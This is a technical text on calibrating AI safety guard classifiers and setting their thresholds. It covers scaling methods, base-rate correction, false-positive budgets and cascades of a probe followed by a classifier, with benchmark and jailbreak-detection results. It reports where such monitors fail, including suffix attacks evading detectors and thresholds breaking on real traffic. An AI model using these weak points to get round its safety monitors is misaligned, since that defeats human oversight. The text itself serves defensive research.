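The formulas are simplest in log-odds. A probability *p* has log-odds *z* = log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ), and the function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns log-odds back into a probability. For a guard model with two label words, *z* is the raw score of "unsafe" minus the raw score of "safe".

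Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one number, *T*:

p′ = σ( *z* / *T* )

A case with log-odds of 4 has a score of 0.982. Dividing by a temperature of 2 lowers the log-odds to 2 and the score to 0.881. Temperatures above 1 pull all scores towards 0.5, and temperatures below 1 push them towards 0 and 1. To find the temperature *T*, one tries different values on labelled cases that the classifier did not train on and keeps the value with the lowest log loss. A hundred cases can be enough, because *T* is the only number to learn. The fit fails if the classifier makes no mistakes on those cases, because the log loss then keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, which pushes every score to 0 or 1.

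Hu fitted one temperature for each of six general-purpose models on half of the test cases, which reduced the ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. This reduction is close to a best case, since both halves came from the same seven benchmarks.

Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it can't fix a classifier that is biased towards one verdict. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 84.8% of the harmless cases in Hu's test, and it would flag the same ones at any temperature. Only about 52% of the cases it flagged were harmful. A correction can lower the scores of flagged cases to about 0.52, but a score that close to 0.5 is almost useless even if it is accurate. A version of the same model trained to reason before answering wrongly flagged 16.5% of the harmless cases, and Hu notes that temperature scaling alone could not produce this improvement.

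A higher temperature also makes some error counts look better than they should. Lek and colleagues count a guard's wrong verdicts with more than 90% confidence. At a temperature of 2, only verdicts that originally had more than 98.8% confidence stay above 90%, so this count falls, and so does the number of correct verdicts above 90%.

Platt scaling adds a second number:

p′ = σ( *a*·*z* + *b* )

The factor *a* has the same role as 1/*T*, and *b* moves all the log-odds up or down, which can correct scores that are consistently too high or too low. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1, the case with log-odds of 4 moves to log-odds of 1, a probability of 0.731. The sample must contain a reasonable number of both harmful and harmless cases, because *b* depends on both. A thousand labels with only five harmful cases would give a poor estimate of *b*. If some cut-off separates all the harmful cases in the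 sample from all the harmless ones, *a* grows without limit, which is the same failure as a temperature of zero.

Isotonic regression doesn't assume any particular curve. It looks for the function *g* that never decreases as the score rises and that minimises

Σ ( *y*ᵢ − *g*(*z*ᵢ) )²

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one. One sorts the cases by score and merges neighbours whenever a lower-scoring group has a larger harmful share than the next. Suppose six cases, from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth are out of order, so they merge, and the corrected scores are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

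That small example also shows how the method overfits, since two labels were enough for it to assign certainty to every high score. A common rule of thumb is to use it only with at least a thousand labelled cases. For a safety classifier, the number of labelled cases among the high scores matters more than the total. With few labels, temperature scaling is safer, and Platt scaling is a reasonable next step once there are a few hundred labels, including many harmful cases.

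### Corrections that need no labels

Contextual calibration replaces the labelled cases with an input that has no content, such as "N/A" or a single space. The idea is that a guard has no evidence about such an input, so any preference it shows must be a bias. Let p₀ be the guard's probabilities for the empty input. The method divides each label's probability by p₀ for that label, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. In log-odds, this is a subtraction:

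*z*′ = *z* − *z*₀

It is therefore Platt scaling with *a* = 1 and *b* = −*z*₀, where a single empty input determines *b*.

One correction adjusts a guard's scores so that a blank message gets a 50% probability of being harmful. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard gives a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies WildGuard's odds of harm by 199. This raises a prompt's harm score from 1% to 67%. The reasoning is questionable for safety, since a blank message is harmless and a guard is right to call it safe.

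Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of correction. They fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to all the other datasets. The table gives the ECE, averaged over seven sets of prompts and four sets of answers. Three of the guards judge only answers.

| Guard | Prompts, original | Prompts, temperature | Prompts, contextual | Answers, original | Answers, temperature | Answers, contextual |
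|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 20.5% | 30.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 26.1% | 24.2% | 19.0% |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% |
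| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | – | 28.0% | 26.2% | 38.4% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |
| Average | 21.1% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 21.3% | 19.8% | 26.4% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration is better for prompts and temperature scaling for answers. Their results support temperature scaling for answers, although the gains are small and the calibration of MD-Judge, which wasn't overconfident to begin with, got worse. The case for contextual calibration on prompts is weaker than it looks. It had the lowest ECE for four of the six guards, but it raised WildGuard's ECE so much that the average over all six rose slightly.

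The mix of test sets also favours contextual calibration. Two of the seven prompt sets contain only harmful prompts, and on those any correction that raises an imperfect guard's scores will look good. Contextual calibration lowered Llama Guard 2's ECE from 30.3% to 14.8% on HarmBench's harmful prompts, but raised it from 13.7% to 39.4% on the OpenAI Moderation set, which is mostly harmless. On ToxicChat, whose prompts come from real users of a chatbot, it worsened calibration for four of the six guards. An operator whose traffic is nearly all harmless should expect results more like these.

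Liu and colleagues also tried batch calibration, which estimates the bias from the guard's average output on a batch of real, unlabelled cases. It raised the average ECE on prompts for all six guards. The method treats a mostly harmful or mostly harmless batch as a sign of bias in the guard. If a guard gave live traffic an average harm score of 1%, which could be accurate, batch calibration would multiply the odds of harm it assigns to each case by about 99.

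None of the methods helped much with jailbreaks. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the average ECE of the six guards was 50.8% before correction, 49.1% after temperature scaling and 43.9% after contextual calibration.

A small labelled set from the same source as the test data reduced calibration error more than any of the above. Liu and colleagues fitted a new temperature on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training set and compared it with the temperature fitted on XSTest. The table shows the ECE on WildGuardMix's test set.

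| Scores tested | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, no correction | 28.6% | 26.8% | 20.5% |
| Prompts, temperature from XSTest | 26.0% | 26.0% | 20.4% |
| Prompts, temperature from WildGuardMix | 19.9% | 19.9% | 16.4% |
| Answers, no correction | 14.2% | 12.8% | 11.1% |
| Answers, temperature from XSTest | 14.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Answers, temperature from WildGuardMix | 11.6% | 9.8% | 8.6% |

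For two of the three guards, correcting the scores for answers with the borrowed temperature made them worse. An operator who can label only a hundred cases should take them from the traffic the classifier will score.

### What a correction cannot change

A correction that always gives higher scores to cases that had higher scores before leaves the classifier's ranking as it was. Let *f* be the original score and *g* any increasing function:

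*g*(*f*(X⁺)) > *g*(*f*(X⁻)) exactly when *f*(X⁺) > *f*(X⁻), so the AUROC stays the same.

*g*(*f*(x)) > *g*(*t*) exactly when *f*(x) > *t*, so each threshold *t* has a counterpart *g*(*t*) that flags the same cases.

So no such correction can make a classifier catch more harm at a given false-positive rate. This applies to temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a positive *a*, and contextual calibration with a fixed instruction. Isotonic regression can do slightly worse, because it gives the same score to some cases that used to have different scores, and an operator can no longer put a threshold between them. If Platt scaling seems to improve a guard's F1 at a threshold of 0.5, the improvement comes only from moving the threshold on the original scores.

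The argument depends on using one correction for all cases, because separate corrections for different kinds of traffic can change the order of cases from different groups. Suppose a guard checks 1,100 chats and 1,100 agent records, with 100 harmful cases in each group. All the harmful chats and ten harmless ones score 0.6. All the harmful agent records score 0.9, and 100 harmless ones score 0.7. Every other harmless case scores 0.1.

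An operator who may flag at most 1% of the 2,000 harmless cases has to set a single threshold above 0.7, which catches the harmful agent records but misses every harmful chat. Calibrating chats and agent records separately changes a chat score of 0.6 to 0.91 and an agent record score of 0.7 to 0. A threshold of 0.9 on the corrected scores then catches all 200 harmful cases and flags ten harmless ones, or 0.5%.

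The operator has to know which group a case belongs to before the classifier gives its verdict. Format, language and product are usually known, but the true kind of harm isn't. Each group also needs its own labelled cases, so dividing the cases into finer groups makes overfitting more likely.

In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe a method that finds the groups itself. They developed it at Meta, which uses it on hundreds of models. The method trains decision trees on each case's features and original score to predict how much to add to or subtract from the log-odds. This correction can worsen calibration for other groups, so the method repeats the step on the corrected scores until the log loss on held-out data stops falling. If the first round doesn't help, it returns the original scores.

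As one safeguard, Tax and colleagues require a minimum total of *p*(1 − *p*) over each group, which matters particularly when harm is rare. Requiring at least 1,000 cases per group would not be enough if those cases all scored 0.001. Only about one of them should be harmful, so finding none would be no reason to lower their scores. The total of *p*(1 − *p*) for this group is only about 1.

In live comparisons on 27 models, the method significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24. On another internal platform with more than 120 models, it improved ECE for 86.0% of them and the area under the precision-recall curve for 76.7%. That area depends only on how a model ranks cases, so its improvement is evidence that corrections by group can improve detection as well as calibration. These results cover Meta's models in general, not safety classifiers specifically. The trees can also use features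 that the original model may have used badly or not at all, so in some cases they may act as a second classifier.

### Correcting for the base rate

All of these methods adjust the scores to the labelled sample. If half the sample is harmful, as in Hu's benchmark, the corrected scores are still wrong for traffic in which harm is rare. Bayes' rule in odds form gives the remaining correction. For a case with score *s*,

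odds of harm given *s* = [ P(*s* | harmful) / P(*s* | harmless) ] × odds of harm before seeing *s*

The fraction in brackets describes how much more often harmful cases get this score than harmless ones do. If that is the same in the sample and in live traffic, only the last term changes, and

new odds = old odds × ( live base odds / sample base odds )

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The base odds are 1 to 1 in a sample where half the cases are harmful, and 1 to 9,999 when one case in 10,000 is harmful. Adjusting for this change divides the score's odds by 9,999, which gives 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. A case would need an original score of 0.9999 to be as likely harmful as not.

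The correction subtracts 9.21 from the log-odds of every score. This doesn't change the ranking, but it doesn't remove errors in the scores either. In the earlier example, where a score of 0.982 should have been 0.881, leaving out the temperature gives a live probability of 0.54% instead of 0.07%. An operator should therefore calibrate the scores on the labelled sample first, then adjust for the base rate.

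Like the reweighting of test cases described earlier, this assumes that only the amount of harm changes, not the kind. If live attackers disguise their requests, so that a harmful request is a tenth as likely to score 0.9 as in the sample, the true probability that a request with that score is harmful is about 0.009%. Harmless requests can differ too, because many benchmarks choose harmless prompts that resemble attacks. If everyday requests are a hundredth as likely to score 0.9 as those prompts, the true probability is about 8%.

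The corrected score can be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. The live base rate is an estimate, and a single attack campaign can change it. It seems best to treat the corrected score as a first guess and check it against labelled high-scoring cases from live traffic.

### Training for calibration

Developers who are training a guard anyway can include calibration in the training. Pham and colleagues did this for UniGuard, which learned from the same cases rewritten in several formats. For each version *i* of a case, let *c*ᵢ be the guard's confidence in its verdict. Let *r*ᵢ be the average probability it gives to the correct label on other versions of that case with the same label. The added loss is the average of

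0.2 × max( 0, *c*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ − 0.05 )² + 0.1 × max( 0, *r*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ − 0.05 )²

Suppose the guard is 95% confident about an agent record but assigns only 60% probability to the correct label on the matching prompt. Its confidence exceeds the target by 35 points. The penalty ignores 5 of those points, so it is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. If the two percentages were reversed, the penalty would be 0.009. Pham and colleagues penalized overconfidence twice as heavily because a reviewer can catch a doubtful verdict, while an overconfident mistake takes effect automatically.

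The target *r*ᵢ is rough. Each training batch held two versions of a case, so the "average" will usually have come from a single other version. The target also measures whether the guard does well on a case across formats, which isn't quite the same as how often its verdicts are right. Still, the results are good. The table shows the ECE on the three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats.

| Version | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
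|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B before training | 49.2% | 41.4% | 39.5% | 43.4% |
| UniGuard without the calibration loss | 26.4% | 38.1% | 25.4% | 30.0% |
| UniGuard with temperature scaling instead | 22.4% | 20.7% | 12.3% | 18.5% |
| UniGuard with contextual calibration instead | 17.6% | 18.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |
| UniGuard with Thermometer instead | 9.1% | 12.6% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| UniGuard | 7.9% | 10.0% | 5.9% | 7.9% |

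The average ECE fell by 35.41 points from the original guard to UniGuard. The calibration loss accounts for about 22 of those points, and the rest of the training accounts for about 13. The ECE hardly changed on ordinary prompts and answers, where the original guard was already fairly well calibrated.

Thermometer, the closest competitor, is a small additional model that predicts a suitable temperature for the guard's outputs on different tasks. It was only 2.3 points behind, which suggests that a developer could get most of the benefit without changing how the guard is trained. That margin may not be reliable, because the results may come from separate training runs. Temperature scaling can't change verdicts, yet the F1 on PolicyGuardBench is 66.8 for the guard without a calibration loss and 64.7 for the temperature-scaled one.

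The calibration loss can also make a guard worse at detecting harmful content. When Pham and colleagues used it without the contrastive loss, the average ECE fell from 32.8% with neither loss to 8.4%, but the average F1 also fell, from 55.7 to 48.2. The full UniGuard avoids this drop in F1 because it uses both losses. A developer who copies only the calibration loss should check how much harm the guard still catches.

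### Scores for stopping an answer

The training loss in *Constitutional Classifiers++* has a different purpose. Its probe scores an answer at every token so that the system can stop it partway, but each training example has only one label, for the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text, and only one of them turns harmful later. An ordinary loss compares the score at every token with the final label. If a share *q* of the exchanges with this opening end up harmful, the average loss for a score *p* on the opening is

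−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

which is lowest at *p* = *q*. Here *q* is one half, so training pushes the score for a harmless opening towards 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues prevent this on purpose, in two steps. They first average the probe's log-odds over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a block. They then weight the loss at each token *t* by its smoothed log-odds *z̄*ₜ:

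*w*ₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ) / Σₛ e^(*z̄*ₛ)

The weights in an exchange add up to 1, and most of the weight goes to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful. For example, a harmful exchange might have just two positions, an opening that scores −3 and a dangerous passage that scores 3. The loss at the opening is 3.05, because the probe scores it as harmless but the label is "harmful". The opening's weight is only 0.0025, so it adds less than 0.01 to the total loss, compared with 1.52 if both positions had equal weight.

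In a harmless exchange with the same two scores, nearly all the weight falls on the mistaken 3, and the total loss is about 3.04. Training therefore puts little penalty on low scores before the harm appears, but a severe penalty on a false alarm anywhere. This suits the system because one flag blocks the rest of the answer.

Each step alone made jailbreaks less successful than plain training did, and the combination worked best. The combination also beat a loss based on the highest score so far, which Sharma and colleagues had proposed for the 2025 system and which trains the probe on only one token at a time. Smoothing over many more than 16 tokens made the probe worse. All these comparisons used thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat, so they show that the loss improves detection but don't measure calibration.

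*Kelp* (2025) describes a cruder method with a similar effect, which trains the classifier's scores towards "harmless" on the first few tokens of every answer and towards the answer's label on the last few. This would presumably train the classifier to score the start of an answer as harmless even when the answer is harmful from its first word.

#### The case for a forecast

Other developers want the score to forecast how the answer will end, which Cunningham and colleagues avoid. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka et al., 2026) cut answers off at many points and had four language models write four continuations each from every point. Another guard model scored the 16 results, and the average score became the training target. The target is therefore low for an opening whose continuations are mostly harmless, even if the original answer turned out to be harmful, and high for an opening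 that nearly always leads to harm, even before any dangerous detail appears.

Their 8-billion-parameter guard flagged 92.6% of 813 unsafe answers by the end of the first unsafe sentence and missed 4.9% entirely. A Qwen3Guard model trained to detect where an answer becomes unsafe flagged 89.9% by that point and missed 7.9%. Both raised about the same number of false alarms on harmless answers containing alarming words. However, 91% of the unsafe answers were unsafe from the first sentence, so the test hardly measures whether a guard can predict unsafe content before it appears.

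*ProbGuard* uses similar targets and does measure calibration. After the first ten tokens, its average Brier score was 79.6% lower than the best of 13 alternatives, and its ECE was 71.9% lower. The comparison favours *ProbGuard* because most of the alternatives were built to judge the text so far, but the test scored them on predicting how the text would continue.

Suppose a system checks an answer at every token, and its score is the true probability, given everything written so far, that the finished answer will be harmful. If the system stops an answer when the score first reaches 0.9, at least 90% of the stopped answers would have ended up harmful, however many times it checked. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, it will stop at most one in 9,000 answers. An ordinary classifier has no such guarantee, and every additional token is another chance for a false alarm.

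This condition is very demanding, though, because the score has to be right given the whole text so far, not just well calibrated on average in a test. The probability also depends on which model is writing. When Kavumba and colleagues sampled all the continuations from one Llama model, their guard reacted on time in 93.8% of cases, compared with 85.9% for one Qwen model. A forecast learned from a model that rarely refuses will overstate the danger of the same opening from a model that usually refuses.

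The 0.5 in Cunningham and colleagues' example is calibrated only to training data in which half the exchanges that begin that way become harmful. In live traffic, the base rate would be perhaps one in thousands, so an accurate forecast would be close to zero. Their deliberately low score is therefore probably more accurate than the score the ordinary loss would produce.

An accurate forecast of harm doesn't always justify stopping an answer. If an opening has a 50% chance of leading to harm but contains nothing dangerous yet, the system can let the answer continue and check again at the next token. Stopping now would needlessly block the half of such answers that would have been harmless. A forecast is more useful when waiting could allow harm, for example when users see text before the check has finished, or when an agent's next action can't be undone.

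A score trained to recognise harm when it appears seems the better choice for a chatbot that checks each token before showing it, and the score needn't be a probability. An operator who also wants probabilities, to decide what to review or to estimate how much harm there is, can fit a Platt or isotonic correction to the highest smoothed score in each exchange, using labels for whole exchanges. The labelled exchanges should come from a trial in which the classifier scores answers without blocking them, because nobody can tell how a blocked answer would have ended.

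## Setting thresholds and passing uncertain cases on

Even with perfectly calibrated scores, an operator still has to choose the score at which to block. That threshold could be 0.9 or 0.001, depending on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Operators usually start by setting a limit on false alarms, because they have plenty of harmless traffic for measuring those but very few harmful cases for measuring misses.

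### From a false-positive budget to a threshold

Before adopting a budget, it helps to work out how many flags it would produce. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million exchanges, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct at the same catch rate, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%. A precision of 8% may be fine if a second check follows each flag, but not if each flag suspends an account.

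Once the operator has chosen a budget α, they run the classifier on a sample *C* of harmless exchanges and take the matching quantile of the scores. In the notation that Tehabsim and colleagues use,

τ = Q₁₋α( { *s*(*x*) : *x* in *C* } ), and the classifier flags *x* if *s*(*x*) > τ

In the earlier example, with a 0.1% budget and 10,000 exchanges, ten score above τ. Setting τ doesn't require harmful examples or calibrated probabilities.

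The operator needs to read the few dozen highest-scoring exchanges in the sample and remove the harmful ones, because a sample of live traffic will contain some. If ten of the 10,000 exchanges are harmful and have the ten highest scores, leaving them in puts the threshold just below them. The classifier then flags almost no harmless traffic and catches less harm than the false-positive budget would allow.

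The operator then measures the false-positive rate on separate real traffic, because the threshold was chosen to give 0.1% on the original sample. Finally, they measure and report the catch rate at this threshold separately for each kind of harm.

### How many harmless cases a budget needs

A strict budget takes a lot of data to verify. If the classifier raises *k* false alarms on *n* harmless cases, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives an upper limit on the true rate, with a chance β of being wrong:

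upper limit = Beta⁻¹( 1 − β ; *k* + 1, *n* − *k* )

Beta⁻¹ is the quantile function of the beta distribution. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to missed attacks, but it works equally well for false alarms. With no false alarms, the formula simplifies to 1 − β^(1/*n*). Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.1% takes 2,995 harmless cases with no false alarms, about 4,700 with one, and about 17,000 with ten.

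The smallest of these tests is a poor choice because good classifiers usually fail it. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the budget, would raise at least one false alarm in 3,000 cases about 78% of the time. With 20,000 cases, the operator can accept up to 12 false alarms, and the same classifier would pass about 79% of the time.

The threshold is uncertain too. If ten of 10,000 sampled exchanges score above it, the true false-positive rate could easily be from 0.06% to 0.17%, and is more likely than not to exceed 0.1%. An operator who wants to be 95% sure of staying within the budget would need to raise the threshold until only four exchanges score above it.

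All these figures assume independent cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which sets thresholds for agents' tool calls, warns that items from the same episode may be correlated, so counting each one separately overstates the sample size. Likewise, twenty turns from one chemistry student's conversation are much weaker evidence than twenty conversations with different people.

### Thresholds from costs

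An operator with calibrated scores can instead derive the threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Flagging a case that has probability *p* of being harmful costs (1 − *p*)·*F* on average, and allowing it costs *p*·*M*. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > *F* / ( *F* + *M* )

This rule comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier should flag anything with at least a 0.1% chance of being harmful. By the same rule, the familiar threshold of 0.9 makes sense if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, which few people would accept for requests about weapons. When a developer such as Anthropic deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless, it acts as if a miss were much worse than a false alarm.

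The rule applies to cases at the threshold rather than to the average flagged case. In the earlier example, 8% of all flags are correct, but the share will be lower among cases that score at or just above the threshold.

Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds of their Gemini probes in a similar way. They minimised a weighted average of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. (False alarms on security questions that resemble attacks had a weight of 2, but they only affected the final test score, because the validation data contained no such questions.)

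These weights seem to treat false alarms as worse than misses, but they apply to rates, and harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the implied costs per case are

*M* / *F* = (5 / 50) × (9,999 / 1) ≈ 1,000

So the researchers in effect treated one missed attack as being as bad as about a thousand false alarms. If attacks were ten times as common, the same weights would imply a ratio of about 100.

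The cost rule needs probabilities that are accurate on live traffic, but these can be wrong by a factor of ten even after correction for the base rate. It therefore seems safer to set the threshold from a false-positive budget and use the cost rule as a check. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, at least 1% of the cases just above the threshold should be harmful. Labeling a few hundred of those cases will give a rough estimate of the harmful share.

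### Thresholds that fail on real traffic

Tehabsim and colleagues set detection thresholds using harmless prompts from one source, then tested them on prompts from another. Their main detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. They set its threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on which of four chat models supplied the activations.

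With only 200 prompts, chance could explain a false-positive rate of up to about 9%, but these rates are higher. A larger sample of Dolly wouldn't have solved the problem, because real users' prompts score higher than curated ones. Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave a lower false-positive rate than those set on Dolly. The other detectors had the same problem. On WildChat's real conversations, thresholds from Dolly exceeded the false-positive budget in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

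Resetting the threshold on real prompts fixed the false alarms, but on Llama 2 it lowered MTK's average catch rate over twelve families of jailbreak from 96.5% to 57.0%. At a stricter false-alarm budget of 1%, no detector that used the model's internals caught more than 41.6% on average. The table gives the results on Llama 3. Its last row is a simple baseline that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability.

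| Detector | Average AUROC | Caught at 5% budget | Caught at 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| Improbable text | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |

MTK has the best AUROC in the study and the baseline's is not much better than chance, yet at a 1% budget they catch almost the same share of attacks. The baseline catches every attack in one family, which adds a meaningless-looking suffix to the request, but few attacks from the other families. The table isn't a fair ranking of the methods because the researchers had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to this model.

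A small change in the threshold can also change the catch rate sharply. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of the suffix attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them when it flagged 7.6%. An operator who saw this jump might reasonably accept slightly more false positives. An average over all twelve families would partly hide the jump, so the catch rate for each family is worth plotting against the false-positive rate.

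Adding examples of a missed attack can help detect it, but sometimes worsens detection of other attacks. The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling the suffix attacks, then reset the threshold to 5%.

| Model | Suffix attacks caught, before | After | Other families caught, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
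| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |

On Llama 2, replacing the same prompts with ordinary malicious ones lowered the catch rate for other families just as much, so the suffix examples probably didn't cause the drop there. On Mistral, the change made everything worse. The attackers in these tests also weren't trying to evade the detectors, and the chat models were all small and fairly old, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

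Calibrating the scores doesn't ensure that a threshold will keep its false-positive rate on new data. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on one image-safety benchmark and applied them to another. The average rates there were 16.2% to 17.4% with uncalibrated scores and 17.4% to 19.5% with calibrated ones. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), thresholds set for 5% sometimes worked on a second dataset, but in one configuration the false-positive rate reached 79%. An operator can't tell whether a threshold will work on new traffic without measuring the false-positive rate there.

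### Passing doubtful cases to a second check

With a single threshold, the classifier has to decide every case by itself. A cascade lets it pass some on to a slower and more accurate check. Kramár and colleagues combine a probe with a prompted language model and use two thresholds:

- if the probe's score is at most τ₁, allow the request
- if the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, ask the language model and follow its verdict
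- if the score is at least τ₂, flag the request

Costs can determine both thresholds. Suppose a second check costs *r* and is always right. It is worth running when it costs less than either immediate decision, which means when

*r* / *M* < *p* < 1 − *r* / *F*

Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 1, a miss 1,000 and a second check 0.1. Without the check, the operator would block everything with a probability of harm above about 0.001. With it, they would check everything between 0.0001 and 0.9 and block immediately only above 0.9. They would therefore check or block more cases in total, but block far fewer harmless ones.

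In practice, no second check is always right. In the Gemini study, the probe alone had a weighted error of 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had 2.04%. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either, but sending many more raised the error again, because Flash could misjudge requests the probe had already judged correctly. Flash misses fewer multi-turn attacks and machine-generated jailbreaks, as described earlier, but it missed 8.7% of already known jailbreaks, compared with 2.4% for the probe. It also wrongly flagged 14.1% of short, harmless security questions, compared with 6.7% for the probe.

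Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. If every request costs the same to check, that would mean passing on about 2% of requests. Passing on 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as checking everything, so the one-fiftieth and 8% figures probably describe different settings of the cascade. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the saving is better established than the improvement in accuracy. The cascade also can't catch an attack that the probe confidently allows, and such misses are more likely on unfamiliar data, where probes are fragile.

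#### Calibrated deferral

The same idea works with two guard models of different sizes. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small guard can handle many inputs reliably and only a small fraction need a large one. That fraction is hard to identify, because an overconfident small guard will classify cases it should pass on.

*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether correcting the scores first helps to choose which inputs to pass on. It covers 18 guards from four families on ten benchmarks. Their expected calibration error ranged from 6% to 28% before correction, and temperature, Platt or isotonic scaling brought it below 2.5% in most cases. A cascade from a guard with 2 billion parameters to one with 8 billion was within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy and cost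 55% less. If cost is proportional to size, the small guard must have sent about a fifth of the inputs to the larger one.

Calibration makes it easier to choose the band of doubtful cases. But if it applies the same increasing formula to every score, any band on the calibrated scores matches a band on the raw scores, as with a single threshold, and an operator could have found that band by trial and error. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) likewise finds that the share of inputs a cheap model can safely handle depends mainly on how well the scores rank cases. Calibration is most useful when an operator has to set thresholds in advance or apply one rule to several guards. *UCCI* (2026), which studies cascades of language models in general, proves conditions under which a threshold on a calibrated error probability gives the lowest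 cost.

The number of cases passed on to reviewers also has to stay predictable. Pham and colleagues tuned a confidence threshold so that UniGuard would decide at least 80% of cases itself on familiar data. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats, it decided about three quarters. A version trained without the calibration loss, with its own tuned threshold, decided only about two fifths. At those rates, an operator with 10,000 agent records a day would have to review about 2,500 of them with UniGuard and about 6,000 with the version trained without the calibration loss.

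### The cascade in Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler rule, in which the first stage can only allow an exchange or pass it on. A linear probe reads the chatbot's activations during every answer. If its score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines their log-odds:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

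Suppose the probe gives log-odds of 4, a 98% probability of harm, and the classifier gives −6. The combined value is 2.2 − 2.7 = −0.5, or about 38%. The classifier's score can outweigh a false alarm from the probe, but a very confident probe score still raises the combined value. Averaging helps because the probe and the classifier share fewer mistakes than two text classifiers do. Training keeps the probe's scores low until harm appears, so most innocent answers never reach the second stage.

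The two stages need thresholds set from different data. In an earlier version of the cascade, the first stage was a small text classifier. The developers set its threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks, because later stages could not catch any it missed. They used harmless traffic to set the second stage's threshold, so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat. If the first stage sends 98% of attacks to the second, and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%, so it is worth some extra computing to have the first stage flag more traffic.

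Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 1, 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The table compares this system with the earlier designs. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

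| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small text classifier first | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final cascade with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

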